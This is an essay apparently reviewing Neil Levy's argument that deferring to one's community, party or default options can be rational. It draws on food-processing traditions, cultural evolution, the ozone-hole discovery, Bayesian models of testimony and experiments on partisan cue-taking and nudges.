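In 1861 Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian desert, after a journey to the north coast. Philip Clarke tells the story in a chapter reprinted in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023). The Yandruwandha people gave the men fish and cakes of nardoo, a small fern whose hard spore cases can be pounded into flour. Burke was reluctant to accept help, and once angrily refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver. Away from the Yandruwandha, the men had trouble finding the plant, which Wills took to be a tree. They found it on 17 May, took a pounding stone from a deserted shelter, and lived mainly on nardoo they prepared themselves. Their hunger went away, but they grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died.

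Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1. Levy says that the Yandruwandha removed the toxin by roasting the seeds before grinding them, and that the explorers missed this step. Other accounts differ. Clarke describes pounding, sluicing with water and baking. He quotes an observer from the 1890s who watched people in Queensland pound the spore cases, knead the flour with water and bake the dough in ashes, without roasting the spore cases first. BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* lists roasting, grinding with water and exposure to ash, each of which made the enzyme less harmful. According to *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, by the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, the preparation only partly neutralised the enzyme, and the Yandruwandha also got vitamins from a varied diet.

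So a single forgotten step may not have killed the explorers. They lacked a whole way of living on the creek, which they had not learned by eating the finished cakes. King survived because he joined a Yandruwandha band, whose women gave him nardoo each day and whose men sometimes gave him fish. When a relief party found him in September, he had lasting nerve damage from a lack of vitamin B1.

### Corn and wood ash

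Corn is a clearer case. The Spanish brought it to Europe from the Americas, and it became an important food in Italy, Spain and later the southern United States. Pellagra followed, a disease that begins in the skin and can end in dementia and death. Doctors soon connected the disease with corn but suspected contamination, and researchers did not trace it to a deficient diet until the 1910s. The missing nutrient was niacin, which corn contains in a form the body cannot use.

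Indigenous Americans had eaten corn for centuries and rarely had pellagra. They cooked it with an alkali, such as wood ash, lime or ground seashells, which releases its niacin. They had no concept of niacin or alkali, and when ethnographers asked why they added ash, they often said only that it was their custom.

Levy thinks individuals do badly at such problems because the effects of their actions are slow and uncertain. A driver soon learns to avoid potholes, but smokers can point to people who smoked heavily and lived to old age. The BBC article explains that cassava, a root that releases cyanide, is an even harder case. Partial processing removes the bitter taste and the risk of immediate poisoning, so a cook who stops there seems to have succeeded, but her family may slowly develop paralysis of the legs.

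Levy explains how people solved these problems by drawing on research on cultural evolution. Practices can vary, be passed on and differ in success, so they can evolve without any change in genes. Someone stumbles on a step that makes a food a little safer, others copy it, and someone later adds another. In an experiment that the BBC article describes, participants placed weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a slope, and each passed on their best attempt to the next. Later participants did much better than earlier ones, but showed no sign of understanding why some wheels were faster.

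People who learn this way benefit from copying steps they do not understand, as a cook does when she adds the ash without knowing its purpose. In one study that Levy cites, children and chimpanzees watched someone use a rake, teeth down, to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over, while the children tended to copy the worse method, a behavior psychologists call overimitation.

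### Copying the majority and the successful

Learners also need to know whom to copy. Researchers on cultural evolution, including Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, describe a conformity bias, a tendency to do what most of the group does. In their models, a conformist's chance of adopting the common practice is higher than the share of people who already follow it. If 60 percent of a village fishes with nets, a newcomer who copies a random villager has a 60 percent chance of using nets, and a conformist has a higher chance. The bias spares people the effort of trying everything out and helps them pick up arbitrary conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

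Prestige bias is a tendency to copy successful people. Observers often cannot tell whether a good hunter succeeds because of his technique, his diet or his friends, so they copy him fairly broadly. Advertisers exploit this when they pay athletes to wear watches. Levy groups both biases under social referencing, which means deciding what to believe based on what people like oneself believe.

In his summary of the book, Levy argues that each tendency is rational as well as useful, because a majority's agreement and a person's success both count as higher-order evidence, and conventions usually embody knowledge. He adds that people copy flexibly, ignoring the majority on a technical question if experts disagree with it and trusting a speaker less if she has a motive to deceive.

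The experiments on overimitation give this claim mixed support. Levy reports that children who saw an adult switch on a light with her head tended to copy her, but much less often if her hands had been full. Adults in another study stopped overimitating when they learned that the demonstrator was a novice. Both results suggest that people discount a demonstration when they have reason to. But in a third study, children were reluctant to drop obviously irrelevant steps, even when the experimenters prompted them to.

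### Scientists and the ozone readings

Levy thinks modern science has deepened this dependence. An expert on ancient climates relies on specialists in sea ice to interpret some of her data, and on computers and mathematical tools that she could not have built. A 2015 paper that measured the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have checked all the others' work. Scientists also follow established laboratory protocols without knowing whether every step matters, because finding out would take too many resources.

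Levy's main example is the hole in the ozone layer. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep loss of ozone over its station at Halley Bay. Experts were sceptical because their models ruled out such a rapid loss and a NASA satellite had apparently detected nothing unusual. As Levy tells it, the satellite had in fact recorded the low values, but its software had removed them as errors, and a NASA physicist discovered this only when he rechecked the data. Scientists had relied on software to filter the readings, and many did not know it.

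Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two NASA scientists who worked on the data, say in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that this popular version is wrong. They explain that the software flagged readings far outside an expected range as unreliable. In June 1984, when the team processed the readings for October 1983, they noticed the flags within hours, almost a year before the British paper. They ruled out a fault in the satellite and compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which they had long trusted. The station's values were normal, and about twice as high. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, gives them as about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone. The station was wrong, presumably because an operator had made a mistake. The team waited until October 1984, when new data from the same station agreed with the satellite, and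 submitted their findings to a conference that December.

The corrected story illustrates reasonable deference going wrong, but it is a poor example of scientists unknowingly leaving their beliefs to software. The team trusted a source with an excellent record and were misled, much as Levy's visitor was by the altered map. They escaped the error because they kept checking. Levy himself attributes the success of science to institutions such as peer review and competition between research groups, which expose mistakes and set scientists' biases against one another. Most communities have no comparable way to test what their members say about the climate, so the success of deference among scientists is weak evidence that it works as well among neighbours.

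### The illusion of explanatory depth

People depend on others for knowledge more than they realise. Psychologists have found that people are confident they can explain how a flush toilet works, or what causes tides and rainbows, but usually cannot, an effect known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Related experiments suggest that the illusion comes from having access to outside knowledge. Access to the internet makes people more confident that they could answer questions without it. People also think they understand something better after hearing that experts understand it, but only if they believe they could access the experts' knowledge.

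Levy thinks people mistake what their community knows for what they know themselves, and defer to others so easily that they do not notice. He does not consider their ignorance a defect, since someone who knows little about a subject but knows whom to ask may keep up with the experts better than someone who has studied it a bit and trusts her own judgment.

But the illusion is still a mistake, and it affects the judgment people need to defer sensibly. A person who thinks she understands vaccines sees less reason to consult anyone about them. Levy grants that it may be harmful for people not to know how much they rely on others. He once suggested that the illusion contributes to conspiracy theories, because people who overrate their ability to explain complex events may suspect a cover-up when the official account does not satisfy them. Deferring well may require more self-knowledge than most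 people have.

### When numbers count

Levy's defence of conformity rests on the claim that agreement is evidence, and its strength depends on how people came to agree. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears it from an informant who is right 70 percent of the time. She should now be 70 percent confident. Her odds started at 1 to 1, and the informant's testimony multiplied them by 70/30, the chance that he would make the claim if it were true divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false. If two more equally reliable informants independently make the same claim, each multiplies the odds by 70/30 again, bringing them to about 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent confidence.

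If the other two merely repeat what the first one said, she should stay at 70 percent. They would have repeated it whether it was true or false, so each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.

Now suppose the two repeaters use some judgment. Each passes on 90 percent of the true claims he hears and 60 percent of the false ones, and they decide separately. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/60, or 1.5. Neither repeater has looked into the matter, but together they provide almost as much evidence as a second independent informant.

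| Who makes the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One informant | 2.33 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Three independent informants | 12.7 to 1 | 0.93 |
| One informant and two who repeat everything | 2.33 to 1 | 0.70 |
| One informant and two who pass on 90% of truths and 60% of falsehoods | 5.25 to 1 | 0.84 |
| One informant and two who pass on 60% of truths and 90% of falsehoods | 1.04 to 1 | 0.51 |

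In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proved the general point that a second opinion adds something only if the second person is more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. The second person might meet this condition by looking into the question himself, or by listening to the first person's reasons and trying to find fault with them. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree with him adds nothing to learning what he thinks. The same is true of someone who adopts only 40 percent of the guru's opinions, if he is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

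In his *Response to Commentators*, Levy replies that non-discriminating reflectors are "vanishingly rare". He argues that people consider whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is competent and well-meaning before they pass it on, so each person who repeats it adds some value. He gives the same answer to Dutilh Novaes's objection that people in closely connected communities mostly repeat one another.

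But Goldman's condition requires more than selectiveness. A person who passes on 90 percent of the claims that suit his group and 60 percent of those that do not, regardless of which are true, is still a non-discriminating reflector. If the group's background assumptions are mistaken, its members will find falsehoods more plausible than truths. In that case, as the last row of the table shows, a hearer who knew how they chose claims would be back to almost even odds, but one who took them to be good judges would think the claim they agreed on 84 percent likely. On Levy's view, the second hearer would be rational to think so, provided she had good reason to trust their judgment.

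Agreement among sensible people can be worthless too. Levy describes an experiment with two urns, one containing three white balls for every red one and the other the reverse. People take turns drawing a ball from the same urn and betting on which urn it is. Each can see the earlier bets but not the balls the others drew. Suppose the urn is mostly white but the first two people draw red, which will happen one time in sixteen. Both bet on the red urn. If the third person draws white, the two earlier bets still favour red by 9 to 1, against 3 to 1 for white from her own ball, so she should bet on red as well. So should everyone after her, whatever they draw. Because their bets no longer reveal what they drew, a hundred bets provide no more evidence than the first two. Economists call this an information cascade.

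Levy points out that a group is less prone to cascades if some members trust their own evidence more than they should, so this habit too may be an adaptation for reasoning in groups.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers usually choose whom to follow. If a thousand people carefully compared several gurus and settled on the same one, their agreement is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they have repeated everything he says ever since. Levy could use this point, since it makes deference informative without requiring each person to check each claim. It helps him only where people have some way of telling good gurus from bad ones.

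### Credulous and vigilant learners

The philosopher Dan Williams, who contributed to the symposium on Levy's book, doubts that Levy's sources in cultural evolution support his conclusion. Levy relies mainly on the Californian school of Henrich, Boyd and Peter Richerson, who emphasise faithful and fairly indiscriminate copying. As Levy reports the objection, Williams thinks this school describes credulous learners. If people succeed because they copy without thinking, their success doesn't show that they are rational.

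The rival Parisian school, which includes Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, holds that people reconstruct a story or technique rather than simply copy it, and contribute a good deal themselves. They also practise what Sperber and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance. They tend to reject testimony that conflicts with a consensus, or that comes from outsiders, people who have often been wrong, or people who have shown them ill will.

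Levy denies that the Californian mechanisms are credulous, but he is willing to set aside the dispute between the schools. He says he also relies on the vigilant mechanisms, and he accepts Williams's description of people who weigh how plausible a group's opinion is, how independently its members formed it, and how competent and well-disposed they are. In the book, Levy treats the schools as largely compatible. People can reconstruct a folk tale without much harm, but they switch to close imitation when the order of the steps seems to matter, they cannot see how the steps work, and the demonstrator seems to be an expert.

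This answers the charge of credulity only in part, because people can be vigilant about a speaker or about what the speaker says. Learning to cook corn with ash requires only vigilance about the speaker. A learner should ask whether her elders are competent and mean her well, and then copy every step, including those that seem pointless. If she judged the steps by their plausibility, she might drop the one that prevents pellagra. But Levy's reply to Goldman depends partly on people checking whether claims are plausible before they pass them on. Laypeople cannot judge the details of climate science any more than the learner can judge the recipe, so their judgments of plausibility will add little. A community's agreement will then provide about as much evidence as the few sources it trusts.

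### Adaptive or rational

The success of a practice does not show that people have good reason for the beliefs that go with it. The Naskapi, an Indigenous people of eastern Canada, decided where to hunt by heating a caribou's shoulder blade until it cracked and reading the cracks as a map. Levy cites evidence that this helped by making their choices random, which stopped them from acting on patterns that did not exist. The hunters may have had good reason to keep using a method that had served their elders well. But the cracks were not evidence of where the caribou were, just as the dice in Levy's example of the investor are not evidence about shares. Similarly, tradition leads Fijian women to avoid the more toxic kinds of seafood during pregnancy, which makes miscarriage less likely, but some give the mistaken reason that a mother who eats shark might have a child with rough skin.

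When he first discusses imitation, Levy concedes that humans may owe their success to being less directly rational than chimpanzees, and he promises to show later that their deference is more rational than it seems. He also has to distinguish usefulness from rationality, because overconfident members help a group avoid cascades by giving their own evidence more weight than it deserves. This is useful, but it is not what he means by responding well to evidence.

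Levy has a better argument that does not depend on evolution. A girl who learns to cook corn with ash has plenty of evidence that she should, because everyone around her does it, they are healthy, and they want her to be healthy too. She can be directly rational without a theory of niacin, since she has good grounds for trusting the people who teach her.

The same argument is harder to make for someone who learns from her neighbours that climate change is a hoax. Generations of cooks tested the corn recipe on their own families, and the groups that got it wrong fell ill. Opinions about the climate have had no similar test, since they are recent and do little short-term harm to the people who hold them. Her neighbours' good sense about local matters may be a reason to trust them further, but they have no record on climate science. Levy replies that it can be rational to defer to laypeople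 if there is good reason to think they are in touch with experts. In his example, an ordinary conservative hears her friends' opinion confirmed by politicians and news programmes that she reasonably believes have consulted real scientists. She would lose confidence if fewer of the people around her agreed, or if experts she trusted began to dissent. Her rationality then depends less on her neighbours than on whether she has good grounds for trusting the politicians and broadcasters they listen to.

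## Political beliefs that follow the party

Researchers have run many experiments on how people take political views from their parties. Levy illustrates this with the "Never Trump" Republicans, prominent party members who declared Donald Trump unfit for office in 2016. Most later dropped their opposition, and many became fervent supporters. Senator Lindsey Graham called Trump a "kook" in February 2016. By November 2017 he was complaining that the media portrayed the president as one, and the following April he said that Trump deserved the Nobel Peace Prize.

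Levy grants that Graham may just have been protecting his career, but ordinary voters changed their minds too. In 2011, white evangelicals were the group of Americans most committed to the view that politicians must be moral in their private lives. By 2016 they were the least committed, which Levy attributes to their preference for Trump. Trump's character and policies had not changed in any way that could explain these reversals, but Levy thinks people were still responding to evidence, which came from other Republicans.

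### A signal that grew stronger

Levy explains the shift by social referencing. Republicans looked to what people like them believed, and what they saw changed during the campaign. In February 2016 Trump was one of several candidates and Republicans were divided, so they had to choose by considering the candidates' policies, personalities and chances of winning. As candidates withdrew, support gathered around those who remained, and the crowds at Trump's rallies, which the media constantly mentioned, made his support look larger still. When he became the presumptive nominee in early May, Republicans could see that most people like them supported him, and each Never Trumper who gave in made it harder for the rest to hold out. After the November election, Republicans also had the example of people who support the president because he is president, especially when he belongs to their own party.

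Levy expects the same process on the left, and thinks it contributed to the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage. Between 2004 and 2019, opposition among American adults fell from 60 to 31 percent, while support rose from 31 to 61 percent. Opinion shifted in every age group, so younger people replacing older ones cannot explain most of the change. Arguments surely persuaded some people, and each person who changed sides gave others like them another reason to change. Levy adds that opinion spreads in this way across a whole society only if both political camps are moving.

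The Never Trump case is a weak example of responding to evidence. Most Republicans would have supported almost any nominee, so their support after May 2016 was little evidence that Trump was fit for office. Those who came to support him because others had done so added no further evidence, like the later bettors in the urn experiment. The alternatives had also changed, and a Republican who still thought Trump unfit could prefer him to Hillary Clinton without any social referencing. The political scientists Barber and Pope, in *Conservatism in the Era of Trump*, found distinct ideological differences between Republicans who had always supported Trump and those who supported him only in the general election, so at least some late supporters seem to have backed him without adopting his early supporters' outlook. But the change of alternatives does not explain why evangelicals gave up a general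 principle about private morality, and social referencing remains a plausible explanation for that.

### Who wrote the peace plan

Experimenters can separate a policy from the people who support it by changing the label. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that the Israeli side had written. Those who believed that Palestinians had written it rated it less favourably than those who believed it came from their own government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both marked down a Palestinian plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side. (Levy describes the Arab participants simply as Palestinians.)

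This need not be prejudice. The terms of a peace plan are hard to assess, and an adversary's proposing it is some reason to suspect that it favours the adversary. Another result supports this interpretation. When the researchers attributed a plan to Israel's government, which was then dovish, Jewish hawks as well as Arabs thought it relatively bad for their own people, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks were judging a proposal from their own country's government, so nationality cannot explain their reaction. They seem to have considered whether that government shared their aims.

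### Welfare plans with the wrong endorsements

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen reported four experiments with American students who had strong political views. In the first, 79 liberals and conservatives read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. The generous version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, along with food stamps, full medical insurance, job training and college tuition. The strict version offered $250 a month for at most 18 months, and no real programme was stricter. The report also stated that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

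Liberals rated the plan 5.46 on a seven-point scale when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Whether the plan was generous or strict had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

The second experiment, with 54 liberal students, showed that they cared about the content when they had nothing else to go on. With no party label, they preferred the generous plan to the strict one by 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats supported the strict plan and Republicans the generous one, they preferred the strict plan by 5.00 to 3.20. Conservatives reversed their preferences in the same way in the third experiment, even though they saw both plans side by side. They reported reading as carefully as students who saw no party label, and recalled as many details, so they were not skimming.

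In the last experiment, Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training programme and asked each to write an editorial that they believed would reach policymakers. Among students who saw no party label, 76 percent wrote in favour, but 71 percent of those told that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. Over half of the students told of the Democrats' opposition also presented the programme as harsh, for example as a way to push people into menial work, compared with 16 percent of those who saw no label.

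Cohen concluded that the party's position had changed students' understanding of the programme more than their judgement of a fixed set of facts. He argued that the party's verdict gives people evidence of what a policy means, because they can usually assume that members of their party share their values. But he thought they also pick out facts and moral principles that justify the verdict, perhaps to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with their own side.

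Levy cites these experiments as proof that many political beliefs are shallow, since people replace them easily when the cues change. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but this does not show that they were irrational, because people can respond to evidence without realizing it.

### Endorsements of real policies

The reports Cohen's students read were invented, and each gave both parties' positions, so he could not tell whether the students were following their own party or reacting against the other. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, avoided both problems by using statements Trump had really made. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on various issues, so they could truthfully attribute either to him. According to Levy, people on the right were 15 percent more likely to support a liberal policy when they learned that Trump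 endorsed it. Liberals did not change their views when they heard that he opposed a policy.

The people most likely to follow Trump in either direction were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump, and self-described conservatives. Barber and Pope infer that group loyalty motivates opinions more strongly than ideological principle does. Ordinary votes in Congress have a similar effect. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reports Hill and Huber's finding that people who learned how each party had voted on a bill moved closer to their own party's representatives.

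### What each reading predicts

These results show that party labels change opinions, which both sides in the dispute expect. Levy thinks that following a party makes sense because voters cannot know much about policy. Even in election years, most Americans cannot name the candidates in their district. But they often know which politicians promote their values, and they combine this knowledge with evidence they can judge for themselves. For instance, they turn against a government when the economy falters.

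If that is right, a party's endorsement should work like any other testimony. Suppose a voter thinks her party supports 80 percent of the bills that are good by her standards and 30 percent of those that are bad. She knows nothing about a new bill and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. When her party endorses it, she should become about 73 percent confident that it is good. If she had instead read the bill and thought there was only a 5 percent chance that it was good, the same endorsement should raise her confidence to only about 12 percent. If she learns that donors paid for the endorsement, so that her party would have supported the bill whatever its merits, the endorsement should not change her confidence.

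A loyal partisan doesn't need to behave like this. She wants to agree with her side or defend it, so the bill's merits and her party's motives may make no difference to her.

| What people learn | If the endorsement is evidence | If they follow it from loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy contains | The endorsement should usually matter less | It can matter as much as before |
| That the party had a selfish motive | It should matter less | They may dismiss the accusation |
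| That the party has gone against its usual position | It may matter more | It need not matter more |
| A good argument against the party's position | They should weigh the argument as well | They may discount the argument |

Cohen's experiments provide evidence on both sides. Students gave higher ratings to plans supported by a party that would usually oppose them. Conservatives, for example, rated the generous plan 6.13 but the strict plan only 4.86 when Republicans supported each. A party that dislikes welfare spending presumably has strong reasons for supporting generous benefits, so its endorsement is more informative. Cohen suggests this explanation among others, such as a preference for moderates.

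Yet the labels moved students a great deal even though they had read the plans' main terms. Levy could reply that students can see that a plan is strict without knowing whether strict plans help the poor, and that near-unanimous support from better-informed people who share their aims is strong evidence on that question. This reply fits one result of the job-training experiment less well. Students who read scientific evidence that the programme worked rated the arguments as strong whether or not Democrats opposed it, but the party's opposition lowered their support as much as it did among students who had read only vague statements of principle. Those who read the evidence may have thought that Democrats knew of some drawback, but Cohen took them to be ignoring or discounting good arguments.

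### Knowing more about the policy

For a long time, results were mixed on whether knowledgeable people follow their party less. In Cohen's second experiment, students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the others did, though the sample of 54 was too small to rule out a modest difference. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little followed Trump more. But such comparisons cannot show that knowledge makes the difference, because well-informed and badly informed people also differ in other ways.

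Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, addressed this problem with two large experiments that separated the effect of policy information from that of effortful thinking. Giving people information weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

Both results fit Levy's argument. A voter who knows nothing about a bill cannot learn about it just by thinking harder, so her party's endorsement remains her best evidence. The results fit less well with the theory that people follow their party because they are too lazy to think. They do not rule out loyalty as an explanation, since a loyal partisan may also find it harder to support a policy once she knows that it conflicts with her principles.

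Experiments closer to real politics also suggest that party labels have less power than Cohen's results imply. PoliSciData's *Party Cues Don't Blind Voters* describes survey experiments by Boudreau and MacKenzie on ballot initiatives, in which people often moved away from their party's position if the details of a policy gave them strong reasons to. PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues* reports that Rasmus Skytte, in a paper published in 2025, tested party cues in actual news coverage and found that most people barely changed their views. Real news tends to be vaguer than invented reports about where the parties stand, and to give more information about the policy. The experiments Levy relies on may therefore exaggerate how much opinion follows the party in everyday life, whatever the reason people follow it.

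### Arguments against the party line

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand ran the largest test of the claim that loyalty distorts how people treat evidence, and reported it in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). Americans read persuasive messages on 24 policy issues, 48 messages in all. Some also learned that the leader of their own party, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions did change people's attitudes, but the messages were just as persuasive to people who knew their leader disagreed as to those who didn't. This held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue.

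*Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (Rand) reports the researchers' interpretation that partisans treated the cue and the argument as "two separate pieces of evidence" and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the experiment and found that the results held up under several further checks. However, the experiment left out the reasons that partisan media would supply for the leader's position in real politics.

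This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans reject arguments because their leaders oppose them. But it doesn't show that the leader's position works as evidence. The experiment would have found arguments just as persuasive if loyalty simply moved everyone's views a fixed distance towards the leader's.

The result also seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments. If an argument has the same effect with or without a cue, then the cue must have the same effect with or without the argument. Yet Tappin and McKay found that information made cues weaker. One possible explanation is that the two experiments told people different things. A voter may use her party's endorsement to guess what a bill contains, and she no longer needs to guess once someone tells her. An argument about the bill's effects gives her something new to consider but may leave her other guesses in place. If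 this explanation is correct, people treat a party's endorsement partly as a substitute for a description of the policy, as Levy's account would lead one to expect.

### Doubting the endorser

Levy predicts that people will also give an endorsement less weight if they have reason to doubt the endorser's competence or goodwill. He considers this reasonable, because an endorser who does not share their values may be trying to exploit them.

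Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, tested whether partisans still follow their party when its motives look bad. In his first experiment, 1,013 Democrats and Republicans read about a proposal to privatise air traffic control. Some read only the arguments, some also learned that their party supported the proposal, and some were also told that interest groups which stood to benefit had lobbied for it. Two further experiments, with 1,582 and 2,460 partisans, used tax policy and described large contributions to the party's legislators. Learning about the lobbying or contributions made partisans significantly less willing to follow their party, though a fourth experiment departed from the pattern. This counts against the view that partisans mainly want to defend their group, since they would then be expected to dismiss such information or explain it away. Telling people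 that the party had consulted experts and the public generally made them more willing to follow it.

This is good evidence against blind loyalty, but it does not fit Levy's account exactly. If people treat endorsements as information about a policy's merits, lobbying by a friendly group should worry them less than lobbying by a hostile one. In the second and third experiments, partisans followed their party less whether the group was friendly or hostile, yet they still believed that the policy would have good results and that their party had the better arguments. Robison suggests that they were partly punishing their party for improper conduct. If they had just discovered that their evidence was unreliable, they would be expected to change their minds about the policy too.

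National Affairs' *Changing parties* summarises an experiment in which Diogo Ferrari told partisans that party cues lead people to support policies they would reject if they thought about them more carefully. After this warning, the cues had less influence. Levy can say that the warning gave people a reason to distrust the cues and that they responded to it. Ferrari regards the warning as a way to help people correct a bias. His result supports both interpretations equally well.

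Trusted politicians can also move people towards the expert view. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports a trial in which researchers spent $100,000 in October 2021 on YouTube advertisements showing Trump's favourable remarks about Covid vaccines on Fox News. They estimated 103 extra vaccinations per county across 1,014 counties, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. The estimate is uncertain, because a difference that large would arise by chance almost 10 percent of the time, even on a one-sided test. If the effect is real, some viewers got vaccinated because someone they trusted recommended it, which takes more effort than stating an opinion in a survey.

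### Whether social approval is evidence

Even if people do treat their group's approval as evidence, they may be wrong to do so. The philosophers Carter and McKenna objected in 2020 that beliefs formed in this way deserve suspicion, because they respond to "the epistemically irrelevant property of being socially approved". A group can approve of a claim because it flatters the group, serves its interests or distinguishes it from its rivals. A person who accepts the claim because the group approves of it would have accepted it even if it were false.

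Levy replies that social approval of a claim is higher-order evidence about whether it is true, and that following this evidence is not irrational. He also thinks that people consult their group mainly to get things right, and only partly to fit in. The group does not have to state its view. If the people someone identifies with live without worrying about the climate, Levy says, that gives her a genuine reason not to worry either.

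Carter and McKenna overstate their point if they mean that approval can never be evidence, since a panel of doctors' approval of a treatment is evidence that it works. But Levy's reply works only if the group meets Goldman's condition for a second opinion, and so is more likely to approve a claim if it is true than if it is false. If a person has no reason to think that her group meets this condition, the agreement of people like her should not persuade her.

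A party is a better guide to some questions than to others. Nearly all the experiments on party cues asked whether people supported a policy, which depends partly on what they value. A party that shares a voter's values is a good guide to whether she would support a welfare plan if she knew more about it, but those shared values don't make it a good guide to whether burning coal warms the planet.

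Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, came to accept climate science against his party's cues and lost his seat over it. He credited his change of mind partly to visits to American bases in the Antarctic, where scientists showed him their evidence. Levy suspects that living alongside the scientists and coming to trust them also mattered. Few Republican voters will ever have that opportunity, and most know climate scientists only from what politicians and broadcasters on their own side say about them.

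## Defaults, frames, ballot order and anchors

Levy makes a similar claim about cues that, unlike a party's endorsement of a bill, involve no statement, such as a box already ticked on a pension form. These cues are nudges, an idea that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in *Nudge* (2008). They proposed using nudges to help people choose better, for example by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria or enrolling new staff in a pension unless they object.

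Levy argues that most nudges are implicit testimony. Whoever sets a default or puts an option in plain sight is in effect recommending it, and people treat it as a recommendation. Following a nudge is then directly rational, since it is a response to evidence and not just a habit that tends to have good results. Levy rejects Thaler and Sunstein's explanation that nudges work because people are "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers". Many of their critics accept that explanation, and object to taking advantage of people in this way. Levy defended his view before the book, in the article *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, subtitled "nudging is giving reasons".

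If Levy is right, a nudge should stop working when people learn that nobody competent chose the option for them, and it should have less effect on people who know more. An influence that works through laziness or habit could continue even after people learn that it carries no information.

### Defaults

Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. When donating was the default, 82 percent agreed to donate, compared with 42 percent when not donating was the default and 79 percent when there was no default. Default effects also appear in pensions, energy contracts and vaccination.

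The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, lists three possible reasons why people stick with defaults in *Default as advice* (2021). Accepting a default takes less effort than changing it (ease). People may also treat the default as something they already have, and mind losing it more than they would value the alternative (endowment). Or they may take it as advice (endorsement). Only endorsement supports Levy's argument that people are responding rationally to higher-order evidence.

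The main evidence for endorsement comes from McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), who ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that a policymaker's choice of default reveals their attitude, and that people take the default to be the recommended course. Levy imagines an employment contract that sets aside 98 percent of a $60,000 salary for retirement by default. The new employee would think that whoever drew it up was incompetent. Levy takes this to show that people expect a default to be a sensible option.

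In *Bad Beliefs: Automaticity, Arationality, and Intervention*, the philosopher Stephen Gadsby explains the reaction differently. A default may be meant to save people time by filling in what most of them would pick anyway. Whoever set it at 98 percent would still be incompetent, but for guessing badly rather than giving bad advice. Gadsby's explanation weakens Levy's argument less than it might seem to, because what most people would pick is also some evidence of what is worth picking.

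Another of Levy's examples comes from medicine. Aberegg, Haponik and Terry (2005) asked pulmonologists (lung specialists) whether they would order a CT scan for a patient, and 54 percent said yes. Others read that someone had already ordered the scan but it had not yet taken place. Of these, 71 percent let it go ahead. Aberegg and his co-authors saw this as a bias, because they thought clinical information alone should settle whether a patient needs a scan. Levy replies that a colleague's decision is evidence too, and should count for a good deal when specialists are as divided as these were.

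An example with invented numbers shows that the reply can work. Suppose a specialist thinks it 45 percent likely that the scan is warranted, and believes that the doctor who ordered it gets such decisions right 60 percent of the time. The order should raise her estimate to about 55 percent, which is enough to change her decision. A specialist who began at 20 percent should rise only to about 27 percent and still cancel the scan. A modest recommendation can therefore change the decisions of specialists who were nearly undecided without changing anyone else's.

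But the doctor who ordered the scan worked in an emergency department, so it is not obvious that lung specialists should treat that doctor as a peer on this question. A specialist who cancels the scan also overrules a colleague, and may expect to be blamed if the patient turns out to have needed it. The experiment cannot separate that worry from respect for the colleague's judgment. Telling some specialists that the order was a clerical error would have helped to separate them.

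Better evidence for Levy comes from experiments that vary who sets the default. In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Steffen Altmann and colleagues found that people make more use of a default when the interests of the person who set it are closer to their own. They also cite field studies in which defaults had little or no effect on people who already knew what they wanted, including one on a carbon-offsetting scheme for environmental economists. Both findings are what we would expect if people treated defaults as advice. Altmann and colleagues conclude that defaults are unlikely to mislead people who are well informed or who think about the default setter's interests.

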